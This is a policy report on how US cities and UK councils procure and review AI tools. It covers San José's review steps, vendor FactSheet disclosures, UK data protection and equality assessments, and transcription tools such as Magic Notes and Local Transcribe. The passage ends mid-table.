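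Whether anyone outside the buying department notices a cheap purchase depends on the city. In one city that gives its departments a lot of autonomy, the IT director said the IT team struggled to find out about purchases below the threshold before they happened. Another city centrally reviewed anything involving a vendor, including gifts.

Cities also adopt free tools without a tender, accepting the vendor's standard terms. The same IT director recalled an employee who used a free transcription tool that collected data without proper consent. The employee could have handed residents' information to a company that might use it to improve its models. Some vendors donate their products. Johnson and colleagues give the example of Palantir, a data analysis company that provided predictive policing software to New Orleans as a "philanthropic gift".

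A city can also "piggyback" by joining a contract that another government has already signed. This saves a small city the cost of a tender, but the city often accepts the original terms without adding any of its own on AI. It benefits if the first government negotiated well, but if that government never asked about accuracy, the city probably won't either. These choices can last a long time, since some state AI contracts run for a decade or more, according to the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group.

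Finally, a vendor may add AI to a product the city already uses, as auditors in New South Wales also warned. Employees described struggling to turn off AI features in office software their cities depended on. One city stopped paying for Zoom because it was uncomfortable with the AI notetaker, but few cities could stop paying for their email system.

Johnson and colleagues conclude that cities most often acquire AI without a formal tender. Their interviews show that this is common, but they did not count purchases, so "most often" is a judgement. The cities might struggle to count them too. One employee believed that their city had never bought any AI, while colleagues knew that it had.

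The usual reforms add AI questions to requests for proposals and AI clauses to contracts, so they don't cover a tool that an employee bought with a purchasing card.

### A separate review for AI

Three of the seven cities had therefore set up an AI review outside the formal purchasing process. Employees who wanted an AI tool filled in a form or opened a support ticket, and IT specialists assessed the tool's risk, whatever its price. One reviewer said that a low-risk tool could be approved by the next day. One city required further assessment, rules for use, public reporting and regular monitoring for high-risk tools.

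One city built the review into the online system that handled all its purchasing, so its staff were fairly confident they would catch any AI. Such centralised purchasing was uncommon. Elsewhere, reviews depended more on employees volunteering that they were using or buying AI, which was also the weakness of Virginia's register.

The reviewers' authority varied too. In a city whose council had made AI reviews mandatory, a vendor told an IT leader that basic information about its model's performance was "proprietary", and she refused the purchase. Reviewers in other cities could not block purchases, and many purchases went ahead even though the vendor had failed to meet the city's standards. These reviewers asked vendors for much the same information, but the vendors had less to lose by withholding it.

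Even a reviewer with authority has to understand the information vendors provide. A privacy manager in a large city said that her department asked vendors for performance figures such as R-squared, a measure of how closely a model's predictions fit the data, but did not know what value would be good enough. The templates that cities borrow deliberately leave that decision to each city. This is reasonable, since an error rate that is tolerable in a library chatbot would be far too high in a chatbot that advises on evictions. But it leaves the hardest judgement to people who may have no experience making similar ones.

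### San José's review

San José, a Californian city of about 970,000 people, has published its process in unusual detail. The City of San José's *AI Handbook* (2024) divides the review into seven steps:

1. A department asks to buy an AI system. A vendor's update to an existing product can also start a review.
2. The city's Digital Privacy Officer rates the risk, based on how severe the harm could be and whether people can opt out.
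3. For riskier systems, the department completes an impact assessment and the vendor fills in a FactSheet, a standard form about its product.
4. If the risk is significant or the public is likely to be interested, the privacy officer consults residents.
5. The privacy officer and the cybersecurity office approve or reject the system. Some cases also go to the city council.
6. The city adds the system to its public AI register, with the impact assessment and the FactSheet, and trains the staff who will use it.
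7. The department reports each year on measures such as accuracy, effectiveness and cost, usually in one or two pages.

An official outside the project sets the risk level, whereas project teams in New South Wales and Virginia assess their own systems. This removes an obvious conflict of interest, but one office then has to understand every department's work. According to the handbook, some systems are hard to rate. For example, a chatbot built on ChatGPT that tells residents how to apply for welfare programmes could be medium or high risk, depending on the context. In unclear cases, the official should choose the higher level.

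The handbook also lists known accuracy as a characteristic of low-risk systems, so the officer has reason to rate a product as higher risk if the vendor can't say how accurate it is. In the impact assessment, the department has to explain how the city could test the system before use, what might happen if it is inaccurate, and who has the authority to stop it. But none of the seven steps is a test, so a department could describe how the city might test a chatbot and then launch it without testing it.

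The City of San José's *San Jose AI Policy 1.7.12* (2024) made these reviews mandatory. The finance department must ask vendors to disclose any AI in their bids, and staff have 24 hours to report harm caused by an AI system. The city must also stop using a system that no longer produces a positive outcome, unless the chief information officer grants an exception. The City of San José's *City Counterproposal to IFPTE Proposal #16* (2026) shows that the policy was still current in May 2026, when it came up in talks with staff unions.

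San José is more open with residents than New South Wales or Virginia. It has kept the register since January 2023, according to the Civic Tech Field Guide (2024), and publishes the vendor's answers alongside each entry. The city also explains past decisions on new technology, including rejections, on a separate web page, *Privacy in Practice*.

San José has also been frank about the weaknesses in its AI governance. In an early self-assessment, staff compared the city's practices with a voluntary framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards body, and graded them on 72 items, from 1 for no action to 4 for established and constantly improving. The average was 2.8 for understanding a system's context and risks, 2.3 for both general governance and acting on risks, and 1.7 for measuring risks, which is below the grade for early progress.

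The city said that the low score was partly due to items about developing AI models, which it seldom does. That is fair, but the gaps it identified apply just as much to products it buys. It had no comprehensive procedures for recording errors, stress testing, detecting changes in performance over time or retiring a system. It also lacked a citywide policy, enough staff training and formal ways for users to give feedback. The 2024 policy closed one of these gaps. The city planned to look for an outside partner for evaluation, which suggests that even a well-organised city in Silicon Valley found evaluation hard to do alone.

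### The FactSheet and the Vendor Agreement

San José's FactSheet comes from the GovAI Coalition, a group of state and local governments that the city helped to found. The GovAI Coalition's *AI FactSheet for Third Party Systems*, adapted from an earlier IBM form, has 23 items with free-text answers. Two are the names of the vendor and the system. The others cover:

- **Purpose and design:** what the system does, where the vendor intends it to be used, the type of model, its inputs and outputs, and how it explains its results.
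- **Data:** what the vendor used to train and test the system, and whether it obtained the training data legally.
- **Performance:** the measures used, current results, biases, unusual inputs, and the conditions in which the system works well or badly.
- **Life after the sale:** updates, monitoring, ways to report problems, accessibility and any independent studies.

A city that got full answers to the form would know a good deal about a chatbot before testing it. The item on poor conditions mentions hallucinations, and the one on updates covers whether a customer can stay on the current model. But the form sets no minimum for an answer. In the coalition's completed example, a fictitious company gives three numerical results for a system that classifies sounds. This would be little help to a chatbot vendor deciding how to report the accuracy of free text. When asked about independent studies,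 the company says yes and offers to send the results on request, and real vendors may take this as permission to do the same.

The GovAI Coalition's model Vendor Agreement is an addendum that a city attaches to its contract. It has ten provisions, on subjects including performance, bias, human oversight, incident response and auditing (GovAI Coalition, *A Guide to Our Deliverables*, 2024). The vendor must submit a FactSheet and keep it up to date. According to Johnson and colleagues, it must also prepare for incidents and fix them, and give the government a way to monitor and audit the system's performance. The vendor must also explain how the system generates its outputs and show that it manages bias effectively (Polsky and Doty, *How Cities Use the Power of Public Procurement for Responsible AI*, 2024).

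Under the agreement, a vendor that lets its FactSheet answers become inaccurate could be in breach of contract. But a city would find it very hard to prove that a vendor had broken a promise as vague as "high accuracy". Most of the cities that Johnson and colleagues studied planned to adopt only parts of the coalition's templates. The Open Contracting Partnership's *Contract clauses* advises buyers to consider what transparency and accuracy terms vendors can feasibly accept, because unrealistic demands can prolong a negotiation or cause it to fail.

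### What 39 vendors' forms disclosed

Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing?*, examined the 39 completed FactSheets that the coalition held in October 2025, including some that were not public. They also interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies. Two researchers independently scored the FactSheets with a rubric from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a non-profit, then settled their disagreements. A score of 1 means little or no relevant information, 2 means some information without specifics, and 3 means specific and substantial information.

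Vendors did best at explaining their products' intended use and its limits, on which 16 of the 39 scored 3. On training data, 22 scored 1 and ten scored 2. One vendor that scored 1 said only that it had collected its data with "proprietary methods". A vendor that scored 2 said it had trained its chatbot for residents on web pages its government customers had published. Vendors also gave little detail about their own governance of AI, and some left the answer blank or gave only a broken link.

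The answers on performance were worse. Twenty-one forms gave no performance results, and 18 of those mentioned a measure such as accuracy without any number. None of the 39 scored 3. Every reported evaluation used internal or proprietary data instead of a public dataset, so a city could not compare two products or repeat a test. Some vendors reported time savings instead, such as a 70 to 90 percent cut in the time it takes to write a report. Those figures are useful to a city, but they don't show whether the report is accurate.

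For a typical city chatbot, missing performance results matter more than missing information about training data. Staff can judge whether an answer about parking permits is right without knowing what data the model was trained on. Knowing the training data matters more for a system that detects run-down buildings in photographs than for a chatbot, because a system trained on images of Phoenix streets may do badly in Boston.

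The scores depend partly on the researchers' judgement, because the rubric was not designed for this form and they had to decide which answers counted towards which score. The scores also reflect only what vendors would put in a document that might become public, and a vendor may tell a serious customer more in private. On the other hand, these vendors had chosen to take part in a coalition that promotes responsible AI, so other vendors may well disclose less. Three researchers worked on both studies, so the two are not fully independent, and the 2026 team volunteered in the coalition while studying its form.

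### What "90% response accuracy" leaves out

One vendor reported "90% response accuracy based on internal testing" but supplied neither the test questions nor the rule for marking the answers. Without these, a city considering the product for, for example, a chatbot that answers questions about rent assistance could learn little from the figure.

The mix of test questions alone could change the city's decision. A chatbot might correctly answer all 80 questions about opening hours and office addresses, but only 10 of 20 about who qualifies for help. It would score 90% overall but mislead half of the people who asked about eligibility, which matters most.

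The table lists follow-up questions that would supply the missing information.

| What is missing | Question for the vendor | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions | Who wrote them, and can we see them? | Easy questions raise the score |
| Sample size | How many questions did you use? | With 45 right out of 50, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 79% to 96% |
| Marking | What counted as correct, and who decided? | An answer that omits the deadline may have passed |
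| Breakdown | What was the score for each topic and language? | An average can hide a dangerous weakness |
| Errors | Can you show us the wrong answers? | A wrong room number is less serious than a wrong refusal |
| Source material | Did the chatbot use our web pages or another customer's? | It may do worse with our rules |
| Version | Which model did you test, and when? | The vendor may have replaced it since |

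A city does not need an AI specialist to send these questions. San José already includes several like them in the handbook's advice on requests for proposals, such as how accuracy varies with the data and whether the city can review any independent study. Each group ends with a question that the vendor must answer in plain language.

A vendor that has run a test should have most of the answers ready. If it can't say how many questions the test used, the city should treat the 90% figure as advertising. A lower score can be more credible. Another vendor in the study reported that its internal chatbot for staff scored 79.5% against a target of 90%. It did not explain its method either, but it had set a target and admitted missing it.

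### Why security certificates don't fill the gap

Agencies often fall back on certificates because they are familiar and someone outside the vendor has done the checking. Kuehnert and colleagues mention SOC 2 reports and ISO standards. In a SOC 2 report, an independent accountant examines a company's controls, such as those for security and confidentiality. ISO 27001, a common international standard, covers how an organisation manages information security.

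Both are useful evidence about whether a vendor will protect residents' data, but neither involves checking a chatbot's answers against a city's housing rules. ISO 42001, a newer standard, is more relevant because it certifies how an organisation manages its AI, but it sets no accuracy level for a particular product.

Kuehnert and colleagues point out that no comparable certificates exist for a model's behaviour, its bias or its suitability for a particular setting. Suitability would be especially hard to certify centrally, since the same chatbot could be accurate about one city's rules and wrong about another's.

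### Why vendors say so little

Vendors told Kuehnert and colleagues that they worried about competitors. Public records laws can make a city's documents available to anyone who asks, and one vendor expected that a competitor could obtain whatever it wrote. Vendors regarded their prompts, methods and model adjustments as their main advantage.

This is a good reason to withhold a prompt but a weaker one to withhold an error rate, which reveals very little about how a product works. Polsky and Doty describe a vendor of translation software that called its accuracy figure proprietary during a competitive bid, when the agency needed the figure to compare products. The real commercial problem may be that a vendor publishing a carefully measured 85% could lose to a rival that merely claims "high accuracy".

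Legal risk also discourages vendors from giving details. A precise statement in a public document is easier to use against a company than a general one, and small firms often have no legal team to tell them what is safe to disclose.

Vendors that rent their underlying model from another company, such as OpenAI, also can't see the model's training data or inner workings, so they may be unable to answer some of the questions. This helps explain the poor scores on training data, but it doesn't excuse the missing performance results, because a vendor can test its own finished chatbot without knowing how the underlying model was trained.

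The form's public role adds to the problem. The coalition publishes completed FactSheets in a searchable registry, where buyers may first learn about a product. One vendor wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on its form, and several forms read like brochures. Some officials are content with that. A finance specialist in a small city said that neither she nor her colleagues cared about the programming, and that they wanted to know how the product solved the problem. That is reasonable, but a chatbot has to give correct answers to solve the problem.

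Polsky and Doty, one of whom worked for San José, argue that cities can demand more from vendors if they act together, because state and local governments are important customers and vendors don't want to make a different product for each city. This is plausible for small vendors that depend on government sales, but less convincing for large software companies. Johnson and colleagues also heard of many vendors that refused basic requests and still got the contract. The Federation of American Scientists wants states to make fact sheets a condition of winning or renewing a contract. That would deal with missing fact sheets, but a vendor could still meet the requirement with a page of generalities unless the state also refused inadequate answers.

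### The form as the start of a conversation

Kuehnert and colleagues nevertheless think cities should keep using the FactSheet to start conversations with vendors. A privacy specialist in one city described a vendor that gave imperfect answers but kept working with the city because the vendor trusted that the form was not a "gotcha". A weak answer can also show a city what to ask next. For example, one vendor wrote that it managed bias through mandatory human review, so a city could ask who reviews the outputs, how many they read and how often they change one.

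This defence of the form is reasonable, but there is less evidence for it than for the form's failings. The evidence comes mainly from interviews with people already committed to the coalition, and the researchers did not measure how often a follow-up conversation produced a real test result. The approach also requires an official with the time to ask and the confidence to persist. A busy official may just file the form, and the city would then have a record of transparency but would have learned little.

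The coalition has so far mainly checked whether FactSheets are complete. The researchers advise it not to base a quality certificate on FactSheets alone, and recommend that cities combine them with independent audits, pilots and tests of the system.

Cities disagree about who should do that testing. Of the 19 employees in the study by Johnson and colleagues, seven thought monitoring and audits should be the vendor's job, while four described evaluating systems themselves. One large city wanted to know whether its gunshot detection system was still effective. The vendor didn't provide results or explain how to get them, so the staff devised their own measures. Johnson and colleagues favour giving most of this work to government employees, because a vendor has little reason to report bad results and city staff are better placed to decide which errors matter to residents. Many cities would need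 help testing a gunshot detector. It would be easier to start with a chatbot that answers questions about rent assistance, because the staff who run the programme already know the right answers.

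## How do UK councils check the AI tools they use?

UK councils check AI tools mainly through two written assessments. One covers risks to personal data and the other covers effects on equality. Both come from general laws that predate generative AI. A council can complete both properly and still not know how often a chatbot it uses gives wrong answers, because neither law expressly requires it to find out. The UK also has a national transparency standard for AI and other algorithms, but councils don't have to follow it.

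### What the law already requires

The UK GDPR, the country's main data protection law, requires a council to carry out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before it uses personal data in a way that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. The council must describe how it will use the data, explain why this is necessary and proportionate, identify the risks to people and set out how it will reduce them. It must also seek advice from its data protection officer and, if a high risk remains, consult the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) before going ahead. An AI tool for social care will nearly always need a DPIA because it applies new technology to sensitive information about vulnerable people.

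Officers at one authority told Fenning that they complete a DPIA for every AI project, and that their data protection officer can block a project over concerns about it. But a DPIA only partly covers accuracy. The UK GDPR requires personal data to be accurate, so a case note that gives a resident the wrong diagnosis is a data protection problem. If a chatbot gives a tenant the wrong deadline for challenging an eviction, the error is about housing law, not personal data, so even a faultless DPIA might not catch it.

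Under the public sector equality duty in the Equality Act 2010, a council must have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination, advance equality of opportunity and foster good relations between people who share a protected characteristic and people who don't. Protected characteristics include age, disability, race and sex. Councils usually show they have done this with an equality impact assessment, like the one Derby's officers wrote.

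Courts can interpret the public sector equality duty strictly. In 2020, the Court of Appeal found in the Bridges case that South Wales Police had breached it by using facial recognition without trying to establish whether the software was biased by race or sex. The vendor had kept details of its training data confidential for commercial reasons, but the court held that this did not relieve the police of their duty. Councils have the same duty, so an equality impact assessment that only repeats a vendor's assurances may not be enough. The court did not specify how much testing would satisfy the duty.

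Testing these tools for bias is worthwhile. LSE's *AI tools risk downplaying women’s health needs in social care* (2025) reports that Gemma, a Google model, played down women's physical and mental health problems compared with men's when it summarised case notes. The result may not apply to the products councils buy, which could use other models. But a council could check for the same bias by running the same case notes through its tool twice, changing only the person's sex. A couple of dozen pairs could reveal a large difference, though not a subtle one.

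The equality duty mainly concerns differences between groups, so it does not replace an accuracy test. A chatbot that misled one tenant in five, regardless of age, sex or race, might raise no equality problem.

Data protection law is the same throughout the UK, but equality rules vary. Scottish and Welsh councils must assess how new policies are likely to affect equality. Scottish councils must publish the results for policies they go ahead with, and Welsh councils must publish a report if the likely impact is substantial. English councils must be able to show that they considered equality, but no regulation requires them to write an equality impact assessment. Northern Ireland has a separate equality law.

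### A transparency standard that councils can ignore

The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is the UK's nearest equivalent to a national AI register. An organisation fills in a template about a tool, including its purpose, its vendor and the official responsible for it, and the government publishes the record online. *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) covers tools that deal directly with the public or significantly influence decisions that affect them. Organisations bound by the policy must publish a record from the pilot stage onwards. Derby's chatbot Ali would clearly meet the criteria, since *Guidance for organisations using the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* gives a chatbot on a council website as an example.

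But the standard is mandatory only for central government, and for councils it is a recommendation. Ministers made it mandatory for departments in February 2024 and said they intended to extend it to the wider public sector over time. The Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) set out plans for the following year, and gave the remaining arm's-length bodies (public bodies that ministers don't run directly) as an example of where the standard would be extended next.

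Few councils seem to have volunteered records for the register. Computer Weekly's *Transparency on public sector AI use fosters trust* describes Sutton, in south London, as one of ten public sector organisations that had opted in. The government's website also has records from Bristol, Camden, Ealing, Newcastle and Warwickshire. That makes at least six of England's 317 councils, and the true number is probably somewhat higher. The whole register, including central government, held only 59 records at the time of the Open Government Partnership's *United Kingdom digital governance story*.

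The standard would leave gaps even if councils had to follow it. It excludes the ad hoc use of assistants such as Microsoft's Copilot to summarise internal meetings. This is sensible for most meetings, but Copilot is the product that appears most often in Fenning's collection of council case studies, and some staff use it to write up calls with clients. Organisations can also withhold commercially sensitive details. The policy is firmer with vendors than most US cities have managed to be. Under the policy, companies selling tools that affect the public should be comfortable with this level of openness, and buyers should make that expectation clear when they invite bids.

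### What 60 councils told the ministry

In April 2026 the Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government (MHCLG), which is responsible for local government policy in England, held four drop-in sessions on AI ethics and heard from 60 councils. According to MHCLG's *From engagement to delivery* (2026), councils said they had no clear minimum expectations that applied to all of them. They had plenty of guidance, but it was confusing, fragmented and too general for day-to-day decisions. Councils usually reduced ethics to data protection and other statutory duties, and had little guidance on how AI affects people's behaviour and staff jobs. They also lacked the skills and training to buy, use and govern AI tools.

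Councils chose whether to attend the sessions, and the ministry was also using them to test ideas for its own support programme, so it had some interest in hearing that councils needed support. But the complaints are plausible, and the first may help explain the third. An officer who hasn't been told what a good check of an AI tool looks like will fall back on the forms the law requires. The data protection officer is also the only specialist the law requires the council to consult.

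Essex County Council's ethics committee discussed a trial of Magic Notes, an AI transcription tool for social workers. Members asked where the vendor kept the data, and staff replied that it was on a private Amazon server in the UK. The committee also considered lessons from social workers who had used other tools, and the trial was collecting information on their experiences and on case outcomes. According to the meeting's minutes, the council had produced a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) to ensure that the tool was safe, but a DPIA can't show that a tool is safe for the people whose care depends on its notes.

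Lepper (2026), in *Information watchdog to publish guidance for councils on procuring AI*, reported that the ICO would publish more guidance on the data protection checks that public bodies should make when they buy off-the-shelf AI tools. Small councils would probably welcome it, although data protection is already the part of checking AI tools that councils do best.

### What councils say they have gained

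Fenning's University of Birmingham review, also from April 2026, found a lack of robust quantitative evidence on the impact of AI in local government. Besides the interviews, it covered 101 published case studies, all from 2023 or later. Sixty included claims or expectations of more efficient services, but only 44 included a figure for any benefit and only 14 estimated its value in money. Fenning did not verify the claims, and found that the case studies gave little detail on how the figures were calculated. Councils and vendors are also more likely to publish successes than failures.

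Birmingham City Council reported that an AI tool redacts a document in 90 seconds, compared with 10 minutes for a member of staff, and has a success rate of 95%. The figures come from a Local Government Association (LGA) case study of the project, so the council probably measured them itself. Whether 95% is good enough depends on how the tool fails. Staff can redact documents by hand if the tool rejects them, but if it leaves a name visible in one document out of 20, the council could be releasing people's private information every week.

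Buckinghamshire Council estimated that Copilot saved its executive assistants 60 to 90 minutes a day, according to a Local Government Association case study. The estimate is based on six assistants, which is reasonable for a first trial but a weak basis for buying thousands of licences.

Telford and Wrekin Council's vendor, ICS.AI, which also supplies Derby's chatbots, reported that the council's AI assistant had cut call waiting times by 16.5% and achieved 99.3% customer satisfaction, compared with 91.2% for traditional channels. People with simple questions may be more likely both to use the assistant and to be satisfied, which could explain some of the difference in satisfaction.

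In the LGA's 2025 survey, 40% of respondents could not say whether AI had made their services more efficient. Fenning found the evidence of time savings fairly convincing for transcription and note-taking, where an officer who attended the meeting can quickly check the output. But a council that measures only time saved could mistake poor checking for good results, because a social worker who approves every draft unread will save more time than one who reads each draft carefully.

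### How Newcastle bought and approved a transcription tool

Magic Notes, sold by Beam, records a social worker's conversation with a resident, transcribes it and drafts the case note or assessment. AI transcription has spread quickly in social work. Global Government Forum's *Scribe and prejudice?* reports that 85 local authorities used one such tool in a single year.

Newcastle City Council is a good example to follow because it volunteered a transparency record. The record shows that the council ran a proof-of-concept pilot before negotiating a 12-month contract with Beam. An assistant director in adult social care is the senior responsible owner. Beam can access personal data, including sensitive categories such as health, but only to transcribe and summarise recordings for case notes. In December 2025 another assistant director approved extending the contract to children's social care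 and adding a report-writing product, according to Open Council Network's *Variation to Magic Notes Contract* (2025).

A resident can learn from the record who is responsible for the tool and what the vendor may do with a recording, which is more than most councils publish. The extension to children's social care is harder to judge from outside. This use is new, and a mistake in the notes could affect whether a child stays with their family. The published decision notice shows that the official accepted the recommendations, but the reasons are in a separate report. The notice does not state how accurate the tool was with adults.

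Kingston, in south-west London, has described in more detail how it approved Magic Notes internally. According to the LGA's *Kingston Council*, the council signed a data processing agreement with Beam that covered access to data and criminal record checks on Beam's employees. It completed a DPIA that examined data flows, storage and access controls, and updated its privacy notice. Social workers have to explain the recording and obtain people's consent. The council's Adult Social Care Transformation Board then approved the rollout. Nearly all of these steps concern the handling of data.

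Councils also differ on what to tell residents. Camden Council's *Adult Social Care use of Beam/Magic Notes* explains that the council's legal basis for using the tool is its public task, not consent. A resident can stop the council from using the tool by objecting at the start of a meeting, but if they object partway through, the council can still use what it has already recorded. Camden's and Kingston's positions may both be lawful, since a council can ask for permission to record without relying on consent as its legal basis. But the difference could confuse a resident who moves between the two boroughs.

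Many councils have bought Magic Notes without competing bids. Tameside awarded Beam a contract worth £89,000, including an optional second year, through a national catalogue of approved cloud suppliers (Open Council Network's *Magic Notes Implementation*). Lambeth waived its contract rules to award Beam a two-year contract worth £96,000, according to Open Council Network's *Proposal for direct award of contract with Beam for the Magic Notes* (2025). A direct award can be reasonable if a pilot has gone well, but the pilot may then be the only time a council compares the product with anything else.

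The Ada Lovelace Institute, a UK research organisation, interviewed 39 social workers from 17 local authorities who had used AI transcription, along with senior staff who had bought or evaluated it. *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks*, in Local Government Lawyer, reports the institute's finding that councils' evaluations concentrated on efficiency and not on the effect on people who receive care. For example, the headline result of Swindon's trial, which covered 184 meetings, was a 63% cut in administrative time. The social workers said they took full responsibility for the tools' output, but they disagreed about how reliable the tools were and how much checking the output needed.

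### What changes when the government builds the tool

Councils check AI tools differently even when they use the same software. In 2025 the Local Government Association (LGA) supported a free trial of Minute, a transcription tool built by central government's Incubator for AI, in 22 councils. The LGA's *Community led innovation in local government* reports that 14% of them completed their internal approvals in under two weeks, while 41% took more than a month. The councils interpreted data protection law, cyber security requirements and the equality duty differently, and some insisted on explicit consent where others relied on another legal basis. Some of this variation may have been justified, since councils tried the tool in everything from team meetings to safeguarding reviews. Minute was also an early version that had not yet had standard security testing, which gave cautious councils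 a good reason to take longer.

MHCLG is now turning Minute into Local Transcribe, a service for councils across England. In a June 2026 presentation for the ministry, Smith argued that councils were duplicating each other's spending by separately exploring and assuring similar transcription tools, and that they risked becoming dependent on one vendor. The spread of separate Magic Notes contracts supports the point about duplicated spending.

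Local Transcribe starts with housing officers and will cover social care later. MHCLG's *Building Local Transcribe for local government* (2026) names Birmingham, Hart, Maidstone, Trafford and Haringey as partners. The ministry planned a first release to a small group of councils in late 2026, about 1,000 users in at least 12 councils by the end of the financial year, and wider enrolment no earlier than spring 2027. In November 2026 Local Digital still said the tool was being built.

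The most important change is in testing. The ministry plans continuous automated tests of how accurately the tool transcribes speech, how good its summaries are, and whether either varies between groups with different protected characteristics. Few councils could do this alone. A district council with ten housing officers might not record enough conversations in a year to discover that the tool transcribes a particular accent poorly. A central team could detect the problem by combining results from many councils. The ministry is recruiting councils from different regions partly to cover their dialects. A central team can also repeat the tests each time it changes the underlying model, and it has no commercial reason to hide the results.

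Minute cost less than £3 per user per month to run, or under £36,000 a year for 1,000 users, not counting the staff who build and support the tool. When the LGA asked the 22 councils in the trial how they would like to continue with Minute, 41% chose a service hosted by central government and none chose a commercial host.

Central testing has its own weaknesses. The ministry would be building, promoting and evaluating the same product, so its tests would not be an independent audit. It has not said what error rate would stop a release. The performance measures it has named for the first phase are the time officers spend on case notes and the size of backlogs. Automated tests also require someone to decide first what a good summary of a homelessness interview contains. A fault in a shared tool could affect every council that uses it.

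Each council would still decide how to use the recordings, so it would normally need its own DPIA, and the Bridges judgment suggests that it could not simply hand its equality duty to the ministry. But if the ministry publishes its test results in enough detail, the council could base its data protection and equality assessments on those instead of a vendor's assurances. The transparency standard binds the ministry but might not require it to publish that detail, because the standard applies to tools that an organisation itself uses, and councils will be the users of Local Transcribe.

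### Do councils need a binding minimum standard?

One view is that existing law would be enough if councils applied it well. Data protection law already covers the misuse of people's information, and equality law covers discrimination, including by a vendor's software. More rules might only produce more forms. The LGA has complained that the national approach to AI regulation gives councils a "confusing, duplicative and burdensome" landscape. An officer told Fenning that one project had taken about seven months because of security requirements, though the work took perhaps three days.

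This is a good argument against a long new standard but a less convincing defence of the current position. Even perfect compliance with both duties would leave nobody responsible for counting a chatbot's wrong answers about housing or benefits. Enforcement is also slow. The Bridges case needed a claimant who knew about the cameras and was willing to go to court, whereas a tenant who misses a deadline may never learn that the chatbot was at fault.

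A binding rule would also help councils negotiate. In *Time to reform the procurement of AI in local government*, written for the Ada Lovelace Institute, Machirori argues that councils lack the power to reshape procurement on their own, and calls for a national taskforce to do it. A taskforce could write better contract terms, but vendors can decline optional terms. If no English council could buy a chatbot without seeing its error rate, a vendor that refused to disclose the rate couldn't sell to any of them. US experience offers some support, since the official who turned down a vendor for withholding performance data worked in a city that required AI reviews.

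MHCLG is moving towards a voluntary baseline. It planned workshops in August and September 2026 on whether it could define responsible practice for all councils, and its *Local AI* page now describes work on shared policy resources that would provide "a consistent baseline". A voluntary baseline is quicker than legislation and would help the councils that asked for clear expectations, but it would have less effect on a council that wants to launch a tool and would rather not find out how well it works.

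The better option is probably a short binding rule that covers only what the existing duties miss. Before using an AI tool to advise residents or draft their case records, a council would have to test it on a sample of realistic cases, publish the error rate, and name the official who can switch it off. For a shared tool like Local Transcribe, councils could accept a published test and run a smaller check of their own. The rule would have to specify the test, because agencies in New South Wales have met binding requirements for registers and assessments without measuring accuracy.

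Such a rule would cost money, and under a long-standing policy central government is supposed to fund new duties it places on English councils. This gives ministers a reason to prefer guidance. Someone would also have to check compliance. Scotland and Wales have national audit bodies that examine councils' performance and could do this, but the government abolished England's equivalent, the Audit Commission, in 2015.

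## What do students, fellows and academics contribute?

Students and academics give governments technical help they would otherwise struggle to afford, but little of it goes into checking whether an AI system works. Students mostly build new tools or draft policies. Academics have been more useful as a source of evidence, especially in New South Wales, where university researchers helped the state Ombudsman identify the automated systems that agencies and councils were using.

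### Drafting a risk framework for San José

The Paragon Fellowship gives students technology policy projects with governments. Its paper *An AI Risk Assessment Framework for the Procurement Process* describes how a project lead and six fellows designed a way for San José and other members of the GovAI Coalition to rate the risk of an AI system. They compared the city's documents with federal and university frameworks to find where their definitions of risk differed. They wrote a questionnaire with more than 60 questions, and the total points from the answers determine whether a system is rated low, medium or high risk. They also prepared a five-minute presentation on AI risk for the city's monthly cybersecurity training.

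San José could benefit from this kind of help, since its staff had rated the city poorly on measuring AI risks. Specific questions should also make the privacy officer's ratings more consistent. But the students designed the framework for use before a city chooses a vendor, when there is no product to test. The framework also appears to rely on a points total alone, without the extra rules that New South Wales uses to catch dangerous answers. Paragon does not state whether the city adopted the framework.

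### Building tools for Massachusetts and advising Pennsylvania

Students working with Massachusetts agencies have mainly built AI tools. The first group came from Northeastern University in spring 2024, according to *InnovateMA* (2024), a description of the programme by the Burnes Center for Social Change, the university centre that manages it. Government Technology's *Northeastern University Student Projects Improve Government With AI* lists their five projects. Four were tools for particular services, such as a chatbot that helps health insurance call centre staff find policies. The fifth was a "sandbox", a secure environment where state employees can try out AI without affecting other systems.

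One of the tools, a chatbot for highway engineers, is now in regular use. Sai Panindra Santosh Kumar Majji built a prototype from a few documents during his placement, which ended in May 2024. The state then hired him as a contractor to finish it. It went live in November after extensive testing, according to Northeastern University's *AI assistant built by Northeastern grad helps MassDOT engineers work faster* (2025). Majji reports that engineers work 78% faster with the chatbot than when searching the documents by hand. The university gives no error rate. This matters because the state wanted the tool partly for new engineers, who are the least likely to notice a wrong specification.

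Another team worked on transport for disabled passengers. The students had started on a more high-tech product but changed their plan after hearing that most users preferred to phone, according to Axios' *Healey admin's AI blueprint for Massachusetts starts to take shape* (2024). A vendor selling a finished product would have had less reason to ask users what they preferred.

The University of Massachusetts Amherst now runs a similar programme. Its students work with an agency for 10 hours a week in spring and 32 hours a week in summer, according to UMass Amherst's (2025) description of the first cohort. The state's AI Center of Excellence reviews each tool before agencies can use it. The review covers ethical use, privacy, data protection and state standards, according to the Massachusetts Executive Office of Technology Services and Security's *UMass Students Present AI Agency Projects to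 Governor Healey* (2025), which does not mention accuracy.

In Pennsylvania, students and academics have mostly given advice. Carnegie Mellon University's *Shapiro Unveils AI Pilot Program Results at Carnegie Mellon* (2025) describes a project in which graduate students compared the state's plans for generative AI with those of neighbouring states. They also made a tool that helps employees define a problem and choose a suitable AI product. The university's Block Center for Technology and Society runs workshops for the state's AI governance board and meets monthly with the official in charge of emerging technology. In 2025 the state and the university signed a further agreement for AI advice. The Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Shapiro Administration Expands Artificial Intelligence Collaboration with Carnegie Mellon University* announces the agreement but gives no price.

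The table compares the four arrangements.

| Arrangement | People | Length | Who paid | Later use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San José and Paragon | 7 contributors | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Massachusetts and Northeastern, first cohort | 12 students | Six months, full time | Not stated for the placements; the state paid Majji's later contract | Highway chatbot live since November 2024 |
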